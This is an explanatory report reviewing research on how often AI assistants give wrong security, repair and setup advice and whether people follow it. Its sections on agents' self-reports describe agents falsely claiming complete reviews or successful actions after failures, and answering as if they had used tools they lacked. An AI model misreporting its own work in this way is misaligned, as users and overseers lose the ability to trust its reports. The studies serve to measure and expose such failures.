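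A company trains a model and then builds a product around it. The model's weights are normally fixed by the time anyone uses the product. In each exchange, the model works only from those weights and the text it receives, called its context. The context contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any results from searches or other tools.

The weights may contain a good deal of information about older products, because people wrote about them online before training ended. They can't contain information about features the company added afterwards, or reliably reflect internal procedures that nobody outside the company has described. Unless the company puts these facts in the context or lets the model look them up, the model has to answer without them.

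When an assistant lacks information about its own product, its answer is likely to resemble what people say about similar products. Human support agents often tell customers that they are escalating a complaint, and the training text probably contains many such replies. That may be why ChatGPT made the same promise to Brooks, though this is a guess. The same explanation would also fit Replit's agent, which lacked the company's internal documents when it wrongly ruled out a rollback.

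Agents don't reliably detect that a tool is missing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested them on tasks after removing tools the tasks required. They often carried on, and sometimes gave the right answer. In 91 of 100 such correct answers the researchers checked by hand, the agent hadn't used any of the required tools. The answer may have come from its training data. Anyone who saw only the correct answer could reasonably conclude that the agent had used the tools.

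*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that people with and without technical backgrounds admitted they had no clear idea how an assistant's memory works. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought their conversations helped train a model everyone shares, while two believed ChatGPT was building a personal version for them.

When someone corrects an assistant, it can promise to remember whether or not the correction will carry over to the next conversation. The correction stays in the context for the rest of the current conversation, or at least until the conversation grows too long, but it doesn't change the model's weights. It carries over only if the product has a separate memory feature and has saved the correction there.

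### How accurately do 2026 models report their own work?

It should be easier for an agent to report its own actions than to describe its product, because its context usually includes a record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested whether agents report their actions accurately. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and nobody broke a tool or told an agent to hide anything.

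In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent failed to look at every file, even though one distinctive line from a file was enough to count as looking at it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in one of these two ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. About 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report.

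Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. However, the jobs were long and professional, and another AI model classified the agents' reports. The figures don't measure how often an assistant falsely claims to have changed a setting on a home computer.

Misreporting was less common in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a test in which a tool had already failed and the model only had to write the report. Six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of their answers. A plain instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and a structured requirement to support each claim with evidence cut it to 0.8%. The models were shown the failure in all three conditions, so a lack of information can't explain most of the false claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores its models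 for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it finds in coding work.

It is harder to measure how often this happens to ordinary users. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task. The failures they found included agents misrepresenting what they had done. They did not use the posts to estimate how common such failures are, and people can complain about a false report only if they notice it is false.

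The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, who rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a particular failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not, which suggests that beginners would do worse. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), AI models that judge whether an agent has finished a task tend to accept the agent's confident claim that it has, whether or not the claim is true.

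Beginners can check some of these reports without technical knowledge. If an assistant says it has sent an email, the user can look in the sent folder. Brooks could not check whether anyone had received his complaint, because only OpenAI could see that.

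## How often are assistants wrong about everyday computing, and how?

Most of the evidence comes from security and privacy, where researchers have tested assistants since 2023. Answers have improved a lot, and the best models of mid-2026 usually handle such questions well. But the studies use different standards for a good answer, so their figures don't form a single trend. Some tests also leave out the kinds of questions assistants used to get wrong most often.

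### The early results

*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, on 122 false beliefs about security and privacy, collected from research on what the public thinks. Many were folk theories, such as the idea that private browsing stops an employer from tracking staff, or that an infected file is harmless until someone opens it. The researchers told the chatbots that they had heard each claim and asked whether it was true.

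Bard rejected 72.1% of the 122 false claims and ChatGPT rejected 70.5%. Bard endorsed 32 and took no position on 2, while ChatGPT endorsed 20, partly endorsed 4 and took no position on 12. A beginner would probably have been safer with ChatGPT despite its slightly lower score, because a noncommittal answer at least doesn't confirm a false belief.

The answers also varied between attempts. When Chen and colleagues gave the assistants each claim five times, Bard endorsed 30.3% at least once and ChatGPT 27.0%. Rewording the claims produced still more errors. A few answers contradicted themselves, beginning with "Yes, it is true" and then explaining why it wasn't. The researchers counted these as correct, although someone who read only the first sentence would have been misled.

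Every claim in the test was false, so an assistant that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show how often these assistants wrongly rejected true statements.

A year later, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of questions in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, mostly from the help pages of security agencies, banks and software companies. Five security researchers spent six months checking GPT-4's answers to 900 questions against official sources. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% complete. Fewer than half (415) were accurate, complete, relevant and direct.

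GPT-4 did worse on the practical questions that beginners often ask. It was fully accurate on 76% of factual questions but 69% of how-to questions. When a question named a product or company, 44% of the answers were accurate, complete and relevant, compared with 60% for other questions.

Prakash and colleagues then gave Llama and Gemini questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, and found the same kinds of error. The table shows how many answers from the three models contained each kind. The counts are not error rates, because Llama and Gemini answered only these questions. The last column is an inference about what a beginner would notice. Phishing means impersonating a real organisation to steal passwords or money.

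| Error | Example | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete menu steps (169 answers) | Gemini told users to open "Preferences" in Safari, which no longer has that menu item | The item is missing |
| Outdated password rules (65) | GPT-4 recommended mixing in symbols and changing passwords regularly | Only that the passwords are hard to remember |
| Missing threats (34) | After a break-in to a password manager, the assistants didn't tell users to change all the passwords stored in it | Nothing, until a thief uses one |
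| Too much credit for security products (19) | Gemini wrote that a good VPN can protect against phishing | Nothing, until a phishing message works |
| Too much faith in HTTPS (15) | Llama wrote that a lock icon shows a site is "secure and legitimate" | Nothing, until a fake site takes their password |

The most common error is also the easiest to notice. Someone who can't find "Preferences" loses a few minutes and has a reason to doubt the rest of the answer. The other errors are rarer but probably more dangerous, both because nothing looks wrong and because several of them, including the password rules and the VPN claim, match what many people already wrongly believe. NIST, the US standards agency, no longer recommends those password rules.

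Some errors could have put people off good products or left them without an answer. Gemini wrote that AVG's security app for iPhones didn't exist, and that AVG's genuine "Hack Alerts" were a scam. It also refused to list the five most common passwords, though the list would have helped people avoid them.

### Real questions for the models of 2026

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that people had typed to a chatbot. They found 14,727 messages about security or privacy in WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations, and chose 270 that asked for advice, 30 on each of nine topics. They gave each question to each model ten times, which produced 2,700 answers per model. They kept the default settings, which for the three commercial models included web search and extra reasoning time.

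For each question, two AI models drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and two researchers merged and corrected the drafts. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 then scored every answer from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as good. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each rated its own answers highest, so the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

| Model | Average score | Questions averaging 7 or more | Questions with consistent answers |
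|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

GPT-5.5's 98% is the share of questions on which its ten answers averaged at least 7, which can differ from the share of answers that were right. For example, a question with nine answers scoring 8 and one scoring 1 would pass with an average of 7.3. GPT-5.5 failed about five questions, too few to estimate its failure rate precisely.

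The checklists also rewarded models for refusing harmful requests, so a low score doesn't always mean that an answer contained a false claim. But Kim and colleagues read the lowest-scoring answers and found that factual mistakes were the most common problem. Llama 4 wrongly claimed that Google Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, can automatically delete inactive accounts. It also mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

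The researchers measured consistency by extracting the sentences that addressed each checklist and using another program to test whether sentences from different attempts supported or contradicted each other. Llama 4 was the most consistent model and had the lowest scores, so it often repeated the same poor advice.

Highly rated answers could also contradict each other. Claude 4.7 twice answered correctly that HTTPS doesn't make a website safe, and both answers scored at least 9. But according to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms that the site controls its web address, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. The first is more accurate because the site's certificate ties the connection to that address. Still, a beginner would probably take the same precautions after reading either answer.

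Two of Gemini 3.1's answers about default file permissions on Linux disagreed in a way that could matter more in practice. Both recommended the same defaults, but only one added stricter settings for private files. A user who saw only the other answer might leave private files readable by everyone with an account on the machine.

The study has several limits. The three judges may share blind spots with the models they marked, although the researchers spot-checked 2,700 of the highest and lowest scores. Two of the marked models had earlier drafted the checklists or were closely related to models that had. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up. WildChat collected its conversations through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so its users probably knew more about technology than most people. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models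 since, so these scores may understate what their current assistants can do.

A second 2026 study, *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues), is less reassuring. It tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from people seeking help on Reddit. Security experts with more than ten years' experience wrote a marking scheme for each question, and an AI model used the schemes to mark 40,500 answers. The average score was 82%, but 14% of the answers scored below 65%. GPT-5.0 did best, with 7% of its answers below 65%, and Qwen 3 did worst, with 36%.

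These scores also covered tone and clarity, so a low one doesn't always mean bad advice. The marking schemes also listed specific false or harmful statements. GPT-5.0 made 7% of them and Grok 4.20 made 13%. One question was about copying a file into an encrypted vault and deleting it securely. The answers averaged only 53%, because they praised the vault but didn't warn that the original file stays on the disk. The user would see the file in the vault and have little reason to look for another copy.

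Newer models were not reliably better. In most model families, scores changed by -3 to +2 percentage points from one version to the next, although Qwen's rose by 16. On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%, so switching to another assistant would probably not have helped.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also left out questions whose answers depended on a particular version of an app or operating system. This kept the marking schemes valid for longer, but it excluded many questions about menu steps, and wrong menu steps were the most common error in the 2024 study. An assistant could therefore do well on this test and still send people to menus that no longer exist.

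### Broken devices and lost files

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Experienced technicians wrote the reference answers. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers and may favour those from its own model family. Most of the models did worse in Bangla than in English.

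The answers sometimes gave valid steps in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 occasionally recommended a disk repair tool before the user had copied the drive. Such tools can change a disk's contents, and the extra work may make a failing disk stop working, so this advice could destroy the files it was meant to save.

The right order of steps also depends on the fault. Prakash and colleagues counted it as an error when assistants recommended a backup before removing malware, because the backup might contain infected files, while Rahman and colleagues counted it as an error when assistants didn't secure the data first. Each judgment makes sense for the problem in question, but a beginner with a slow, crashing laptop may not know whether it has a virus or a failing disk.

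Phone repair had the worst safety results. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge rated each answer as safe or unsafe, and many of Claude's failures were missing or weak warnings, for example about batteries. The scores therefore don't necessarily mean that three-quarters of the answers contained dangerous instructions. The researchers had asked for concise answers, which may have left less room for warnings.

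### When someone else controls the device

Correct instructions can put a person in danger if someone else has access to their phone or accounts. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied questions from people whose partners or former partners used technology to watch, harass or control them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two assistants for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee.

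Researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and 86% failed on at least one of these (the paper's introduction gives 81%). The standard was strict, since leaving out one important fact was enough to fail. More worryingly, they judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe, even though their prompt had told GPT-4o to prioritise the user's safety.

An assistant's instructions for removing spyware from a phone and changing passwords may work as described but still lead to harm, because an abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent or destroy evidence. Prakash and colleagues found 80 answers that should have warned about escalation but didn't. Answers also commonly recommended an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, which offers little protection if the abuser can unlock the phone and read the messages.

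Other advice was wrong. In 21 cases the assistants recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. In 10 cases they listed supposed signs of spyware, such as static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups, which the researchers had not found reliable in their work with survivors. People who already believe that malware causes visible problems could easily take a phone without these signs as proof that nobody is watching them.

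The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the answers and how difficult it would be. Aimee's answers received the best average ratings on both, although experts had judged them unsafe most often. Survivors didn't rate the answers that experts considered perfect significantly differently from the rest, but only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. The survivors noticed some dangers. They mentioned fear of provoking the abuser 72 times in their comments, probably because they understood their own situations better than any assistant could from one question.

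Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 have the same problem. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' test, most models gave instructions for removing spyware without mentioning that removing it could trigger violence. One suggested wearing a disguise to a shop, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

A less dangerous version of this problem can arise when an employer, a parent or someone else manages the device. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a summary by the team that ran the two Prakash studies, proposes a better test than accuracy alone: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

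### Free apps, search summaries and support bots

Beginners may not use the models that these studies tested. Many get answers from a free app, a summary above their search results or a chat window on a company's website. There is little evidence on how accurate these tools are.

The best evidence about free apps is indirect. Companies often run free services on smaller models, and Meiklejohn and colleagues found that size made little difference within a model family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within 1 percentage point of the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a free service may also limit web search or reasoning time, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those limits. Llama 4's results show that an inexpensive model can be much worse.

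None of these studies tested an ordinary company support bot. The closest examples are Ruth and Aimee, specialised assistants built on Claude and GPT, and neither did better than the general models. A company can improve its bot by giving it the right documents, as Replit did, but users can't tell from a specialised name whether the company has done so.

Assistants also used to invent many of their links. In 2023 ChatGPT gave Chen and colleagues 946 links when they asked for its sources, and 67.7% led to pages that had apparently never existed. It had no access to the web at the time. In the 2024 study only 5 of GPT-4's 123 links failed, but it gave email addresses in six answers and none of the addresses worked. The researchers asked for different things in the two studies, so better models may not fully explain the drop in bad links.

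Web search has created a different danger, because an assistant can find a real phone number that belongs to a criminal. In September 2026, *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI were directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that travellers were losing thousands of dollars to this kind of scam.

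Neither report shows how often this happens. A fraudulent number is harder to recognise than an invented one because somebody answers the call. A web search for the number may bring up the same fake pages. For a bank, the number printed on the card is safer.

### What a 2% failure rate would mean

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that 2% of an assistant's answers contain a serious mistake, and that the mistakes occur at random. Someone who asks three questions a week asks 156 in a year. Over that year they would get about three seriously wrong answers, with a 96% chance of getting at least one. The chance passes 50% at the 35th question, which they would reach in about 12 weeks.

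If a million people each ask one question a week, the assistant gives 20,000 seriously wrong answers a week. Even if only one in a hundred of those causes someone to lose a file, an account or money, that is 200 people a week, or about 10,400 a year.

Mistakes are concentrated in certain questions, including some that every model gets wrong. People who ask those questions may get bad advice again and again, while others almost never do. A popular assistant can also repeat one mistake to everyone who asks the same question, whereas a neighbour who misunderstands backups misleads only a few people.

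A 2% failure rate could still be better than the alternatives. Rahman and colleagues found misleading and potentially unsafe suggestions in the Reddit discussions they collected, and Meiklejohn and colleagues rarely used Reddit's advice in their marking schemes because so much of it was unhelpful or inaccurate. None of these studies measured how often a beginner would get bad advice from a forum, a relative or a repair shop, so they don't show whether people would be safer asking an assistant or someone else.

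## When do people act on false technical advice, and do they learn to distrust it?

The most direct evidence on whether people act on false computer advice comes from a small Canadian experiment. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot that gave bad advice on some of the tasks. Twelve of them followed at least some of the bad advice.

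### Setting up a laptop with bad advice

The participants had used Windows but were not security professionals. They had to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a new laptop, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. They thought the researchers wanted to know how useful the chatbot was.

Participants had five tasks: choosing a password, setting up antivirus software, configuring the firewall (which controls the network connections a computer accepts), deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. The researchers had altered the chatbot to give bad advice on each person's last two tasks. They varied the task order, so six people received bad advice on each task. After every task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with recordings of what participants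 had done on the computer.

Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants followed the chatbot's bad advice on 16 of 30 tasks. These counts are inconsistent, since eight people following two pieces of advice each and four following one would make 20. One reason may be that at least one participant asked questions that didn't elicit the bad advice. By either count, participants followed the bad advice more than half the time.

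The table shows how many people trusted the chatbot on each task when its advice was bad. Two of the 30 ratings are missing.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run two or more programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming connections | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the work laptop's drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
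| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |

### Why some of the advice was convincing

Two antivirus programs running on the same computer can interfere with each other, so the usual advice is to run only one. The chatbot argued for running two because one might catch what the other missed. This fits the common idea that more protection is always better, and one participant called it "a smart move". The participants who objected did so mostly because they had already heard the rule about running only one, which they could not have learned from the chatbot's answer.

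The chatbot's advice to turn off the screen lock for convenience clashed with what people already believed. People don't need to understand how a screen lock works to see that a stranger could use an unlocked laptop. Only one person trusted the advice, and that person turned the lock off. People used the same intuition before the chatbot's advice turned bad, when it still made occasional mistakes of its own. It sometimes suggested a delay of 30 minutes or more before the screen locked, and five people distrusted it on this task while three trusted it. One person who was told to allow 45 minutes found the idea "absurd" and ignored it.

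The chatbot claimed that long passwords were outdated. The researchers expected people to reject this advice just as easily, but opinion was split. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are so used to password rules varying between websites that they took the claim for another such rule. Official password advice has also changed in recent years, which makes such a claim harder to dismiss.

Participants seemed to know least about antivirus software and firewalls. The right advice was to leave the firewall on and change nothing, but one person who received it complained that the chatbot hadn't explained how to set the firewall up. Another, who received the bad advice, thought its additional rules were "secure and good for companies". These are only two comments, but they suggest that a long list of harmful steps can seem more thorough and helpful to a beginner than correct advice to do nothing.

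The encryption advice was risky even though most people distrusted it. It told them to leave the drive as it was, so anyone too confused to act ended up following it. One participant received contradictory answers, gave up on the task and left the laptop unencrypted. Another ignored the advice and asked the chatbot how to encrypt the drive, and its instructions worked.

### Judging the advice by the directions

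Participants could see at once whether the chatbot's directions through the Windows menus were right, and they seem to have judged the rest of its advice by those directions. The person who gave up on encryption rated the chatbot 2 out of 5 for that task. The chatbot next advised turning off the screen lock, and this person thought the advice was wrong but raised the rating to 3. The only explanation the researchers could find in the chat was that the directions to the setting were accurate. Another participant gave full marks for two pieces of bad advice and mentioned that the Windows 10 instructions matched the screen.

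One participant lost all trust in the chatbot over directions that were correct. The directions were for the Windows firewall, but the participant tried to follow them in the settings of an antivirus program, where nothing matched. The advice deserved distrust, but not for that reason. In a pilot with three people, the chatbot did get some menus wrong. One pilot participant received bad directions and then bad password advice, and said that their trust was "shattered".

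Checking whether a menu item exists is a poor way to judge an ordinary assistant's advice too, because whether the directions are up to date has little to do with whether changing the setting is a good idea. A user may reject sound security advice because a menu item is missing, or accept bad advice because the item is there.

### Following advice without trusting it

Participants distrusted the chatbot on 17 of the 28 rated tasks where it gave bad advice, and distrust was more common than refusal. Four people gave it very low ratings and still completed the task. One had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI and wrote that a chatbot couldn't be trusted to help an average person set up a computer securely, but opened the two ports anyway.

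The participants' comments suggest that they followed advice they distrusted because they had a task to finish and didn't know what else to do. People who suspect that an answer is wrong still need a better one before they can act differently. A beginner at home is in a similar position when the internet connection has failed and the assistant's suggestion is the only one available.

Some participants also rejected one piece of advice without becoming warier of the next. One gave the chatbot the lowest possible rating for its screen lock advice, raised the rating to 3 on the password task, and then made a password from a person's name and a pet's name. Another excused the screen lock advice, supposing that the chatbot was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. Some participants did become warier, including one who followed the encryption advice but stopped "blindly following"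 the chatbot when it came to the screen lock.

Each task had six participants, so one person changing their mind would move a result by 17 percentage points. Several features of the experiment probably made people more compliant than they would be at home. They couldn't look anything up because they had no internet access. The chatbot supposedly came from their employer, and one participant trusted it "because I was told to use it". They also knew researchers were watching and may have felt they had to finish.

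Other features of the experiment probably made participants less likely to follow the bad advice. Four of the 15 worked as software engineers or developers, and some of the advice was cruder than a good assistant would be likely to produce in 2026. The bad advice also always came after three tasks with mostly good advice, so the experiment can't show whether that good start made people more trusting. Twelve out of 15 is therefore not an estimate of how many people act on bad advice in everyday life. The participants' reasons are more useful, because they show what people rely on when they can't judge the advice.

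### Do people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

Two pieces of bad advice may be too few to learn from. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that gave people more chances to learn. The questions covered science, logic and probability, with a few general facts, and none required participants to do anything on a computer. One asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size.

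In the first three experiments, students answered 30 questions with two possible answers each and got about half right. Most students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, spending up to five minutes on each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

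Some students learned the right answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), while others never did. The table shows how many switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | The student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right every time so far | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
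| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (part of 420 students) | The one they were surest of, which was right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (part of 420 students) | The one they were surest of, which was right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test, because the researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer at the end. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the assistant that had been right until then, but only 21% gave in to the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, 48% gave in to the always-wrong assistant and 38% to the helpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students without feedback therefore showed no measurable sign of learning to distrust the assistant after four wrong answers in a row.

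The 67% is worrying because these students had started out right and were, on average, 95% sure of their answer. They had correctly learned from the feedback that the assistant was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. The best assistants now get most everyday questions right, so most people's experience is probably similar to this group's.

Feedback gave people limited protection when they were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% of students followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure of their answers would have switched by chance, so the assistant's arguments still had some effect. Across all three groups, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The instructions had warned them that the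 assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

These students also followed advice they had reason to doubt, much like the people setting up laptops in Canada. They rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still switched to its answer. In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted many of the false claims in the early conversations. They switched to the assistant's answer in 48% of disagreements when it was wrong and 81% when it was right. But rejecting some of its claims didn't make them more careful on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

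Trust in the assistant started high and fell only when feedback exposed its mistakes. Beginners may therefore trust a new assistant before it has proved itself, though one might expect them to be cautious at first.

The experiments have limits. The students were not paid for accuracy and lost nothing by being wrong. The researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade them, whereas an ordinary assistant makes mistakes without such an instruction. All five conversations took place in one session, but people use the same assistant for months. Feedback was either authoritative or absent, while in everyday life people often get something in between, such as a friend's opinion or a device that only partly works.

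### AI and human advisers

Beginners used to take many computer questions to a relative or a colleague. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human ones. They recruited US adults online and gave everyone feedback. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5, and others with a fellow participant who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

People ended up agreeing with the AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. A perfect record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

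The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones. Length and reasoning may explain part of the AI's advantage, because in the third experiment a conversation persuaded 42% of students overall, while a bare statement of the answer, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, persuaded only 17%.

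The human advisers were much less convincing when they were wrong. In the last conversation, they won over 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI won over 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for computer advice, a neighbour who is wrong about backups may give a muddled explanation that makes people suspicious, while an assistant gives the same wrong advice clearly. But the human advisers were strangers who often knew little about the question, so they were poor substitutes for a repair technician or a relative who works in IT.

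### Who resists a wrong answer?

Across the four experiments, people were best protected against false advice when they were already sure of the right answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% sure of their answer were about equally easy to move towards the truth and away from it. When people were 90% sure, the AI adviser was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth. Such protection is little help to beginners, who mostly ask about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

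People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for a typical difference between people (one standard deviation). People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were slightly more accurate to begin with, but they were not detectably harder to persuade. Nobody has shown that this also holds for self-rated knowledge of computing. In the Canadian experiment, knowing one specific rule, such as running only one antivirus program, protected people, so a few facts of that kind may be more useful than general confidence with computers.

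People may also miss a warning sign because they are focused on something else. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of AI answers in which one answer contained some form of manipulation. Participants often noticed an overconfident tone, but they were more likely to miss subtler attempts to steer them when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. A beginner halfway through a list of setup steps may well be doing both.

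### Which computer tasks give feedback?

If people need feedback to learn which answers to doubt, they should learn much faster from some computer tasks than from others. The table sorts common tasks by what happens when the advice is wrong. This sorting is an inference from how the tasks work, and neither Jones and colleagues nor Lit and colleagues tested it.

| Task | How bad advice fails | What the user sees | What would reveal the mistake |
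|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a setting | Visibly | The menu item is missing | The screen itself |
| Getting a printer to work | Visibly | Nothing prints | Printing a page |
| Recovering a deleted file | Unclearly | The file doesn't come back | Trying another method, which might also fail |
| Backing up photos | Silently | The photos are still on the phone | Opening some of them from the backup on another device |
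| Opening a port for a camera | Silently | The camera works | A trained person looking at the router's settings |
| Wiping files before selling a laptop | Silently | The files are gone from their folder | Running a file recovery program before the sale |
| Hiding browsing from an employer | Silently | The browser's history is empty | Asking what the employer records |
| Looking for spyware on a phone | Silently | The phone behaves normally | An examination by a specialist |

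False advice to give up is particularly hard to learn from, because a user who believes it stops trying and never finds out it was wrong. Jason Lemkin discovered that the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback only because he tried it anyway.

Some tasks give misleading feedback. If switching off the firewall gets a printer working, the user may count the advice as a success and trust the assistant more next time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback was always about what the assistant had got right or wrong, whereas a working printer doesn't show whether it was safe to switch off the firewall.

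Visible successes can also make people trust the assistant on tasks where they can't see the result. Suppose someone asks 50 questions a year and would notice a wrong answer to 40 of them but not to the other 10. If 5% of the 40 answers are wrong, the user will notice two mistakes. They will notice the same two whether 5% or 30% of the other 10 answers are wrong, and will consider the assistant equally reliable in both cases. Whatever the real numbers are, people can't use the mistakes they notice to work out how often the assistant is wrong on the other tasks.

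None of the five pieces of bad advice in the Canadian experiment caused anything that looked like a failure. A short password, for example, lets its owner in just as well as a long one. The participants' main feedback was whether the menus matched the advice, and their ratings followed it.

### How often do people check or challenge answers?

People can question an answer or look it up without waiting for feedback. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, taken from two large collections of real conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

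The doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group more often (14.0%) than those about writing (5.2%). A plausible reason is that technical advice often fails visibly, so users can easily object that it didn't work. If so, the figure is weak evidence of whether people question advice on backups or privacy, where failures may be harder to see.

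The 28.7% figure could overestimate or underestimate how often people check. The records don't show whether someone searched the web or asked a friend. They also leave out any answer the user didn't reply to, including the last one in many conversations, which may be the one the user acted on. Asking the assistant "are you sure?" counts as checking, though it brings in no independent evidence. Another AI model sorted the replies, and a person reviewed only a sample of those it had marked as checking or challenging.

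People may question an answer less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude had produced something such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic points out that they may have been testing the result elsewhere. But a beginner who receives a script for cleaning up a hard drive can't read it, and could lose files by running it as a test.

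People describe themselves as more careful than they appear in these records. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the end of 2024. Of those who used AI assistants, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Some of those who said they always verified answers also said they accepted AI-written summaries without checking them. The paper also cites surveys that found less checking, including one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

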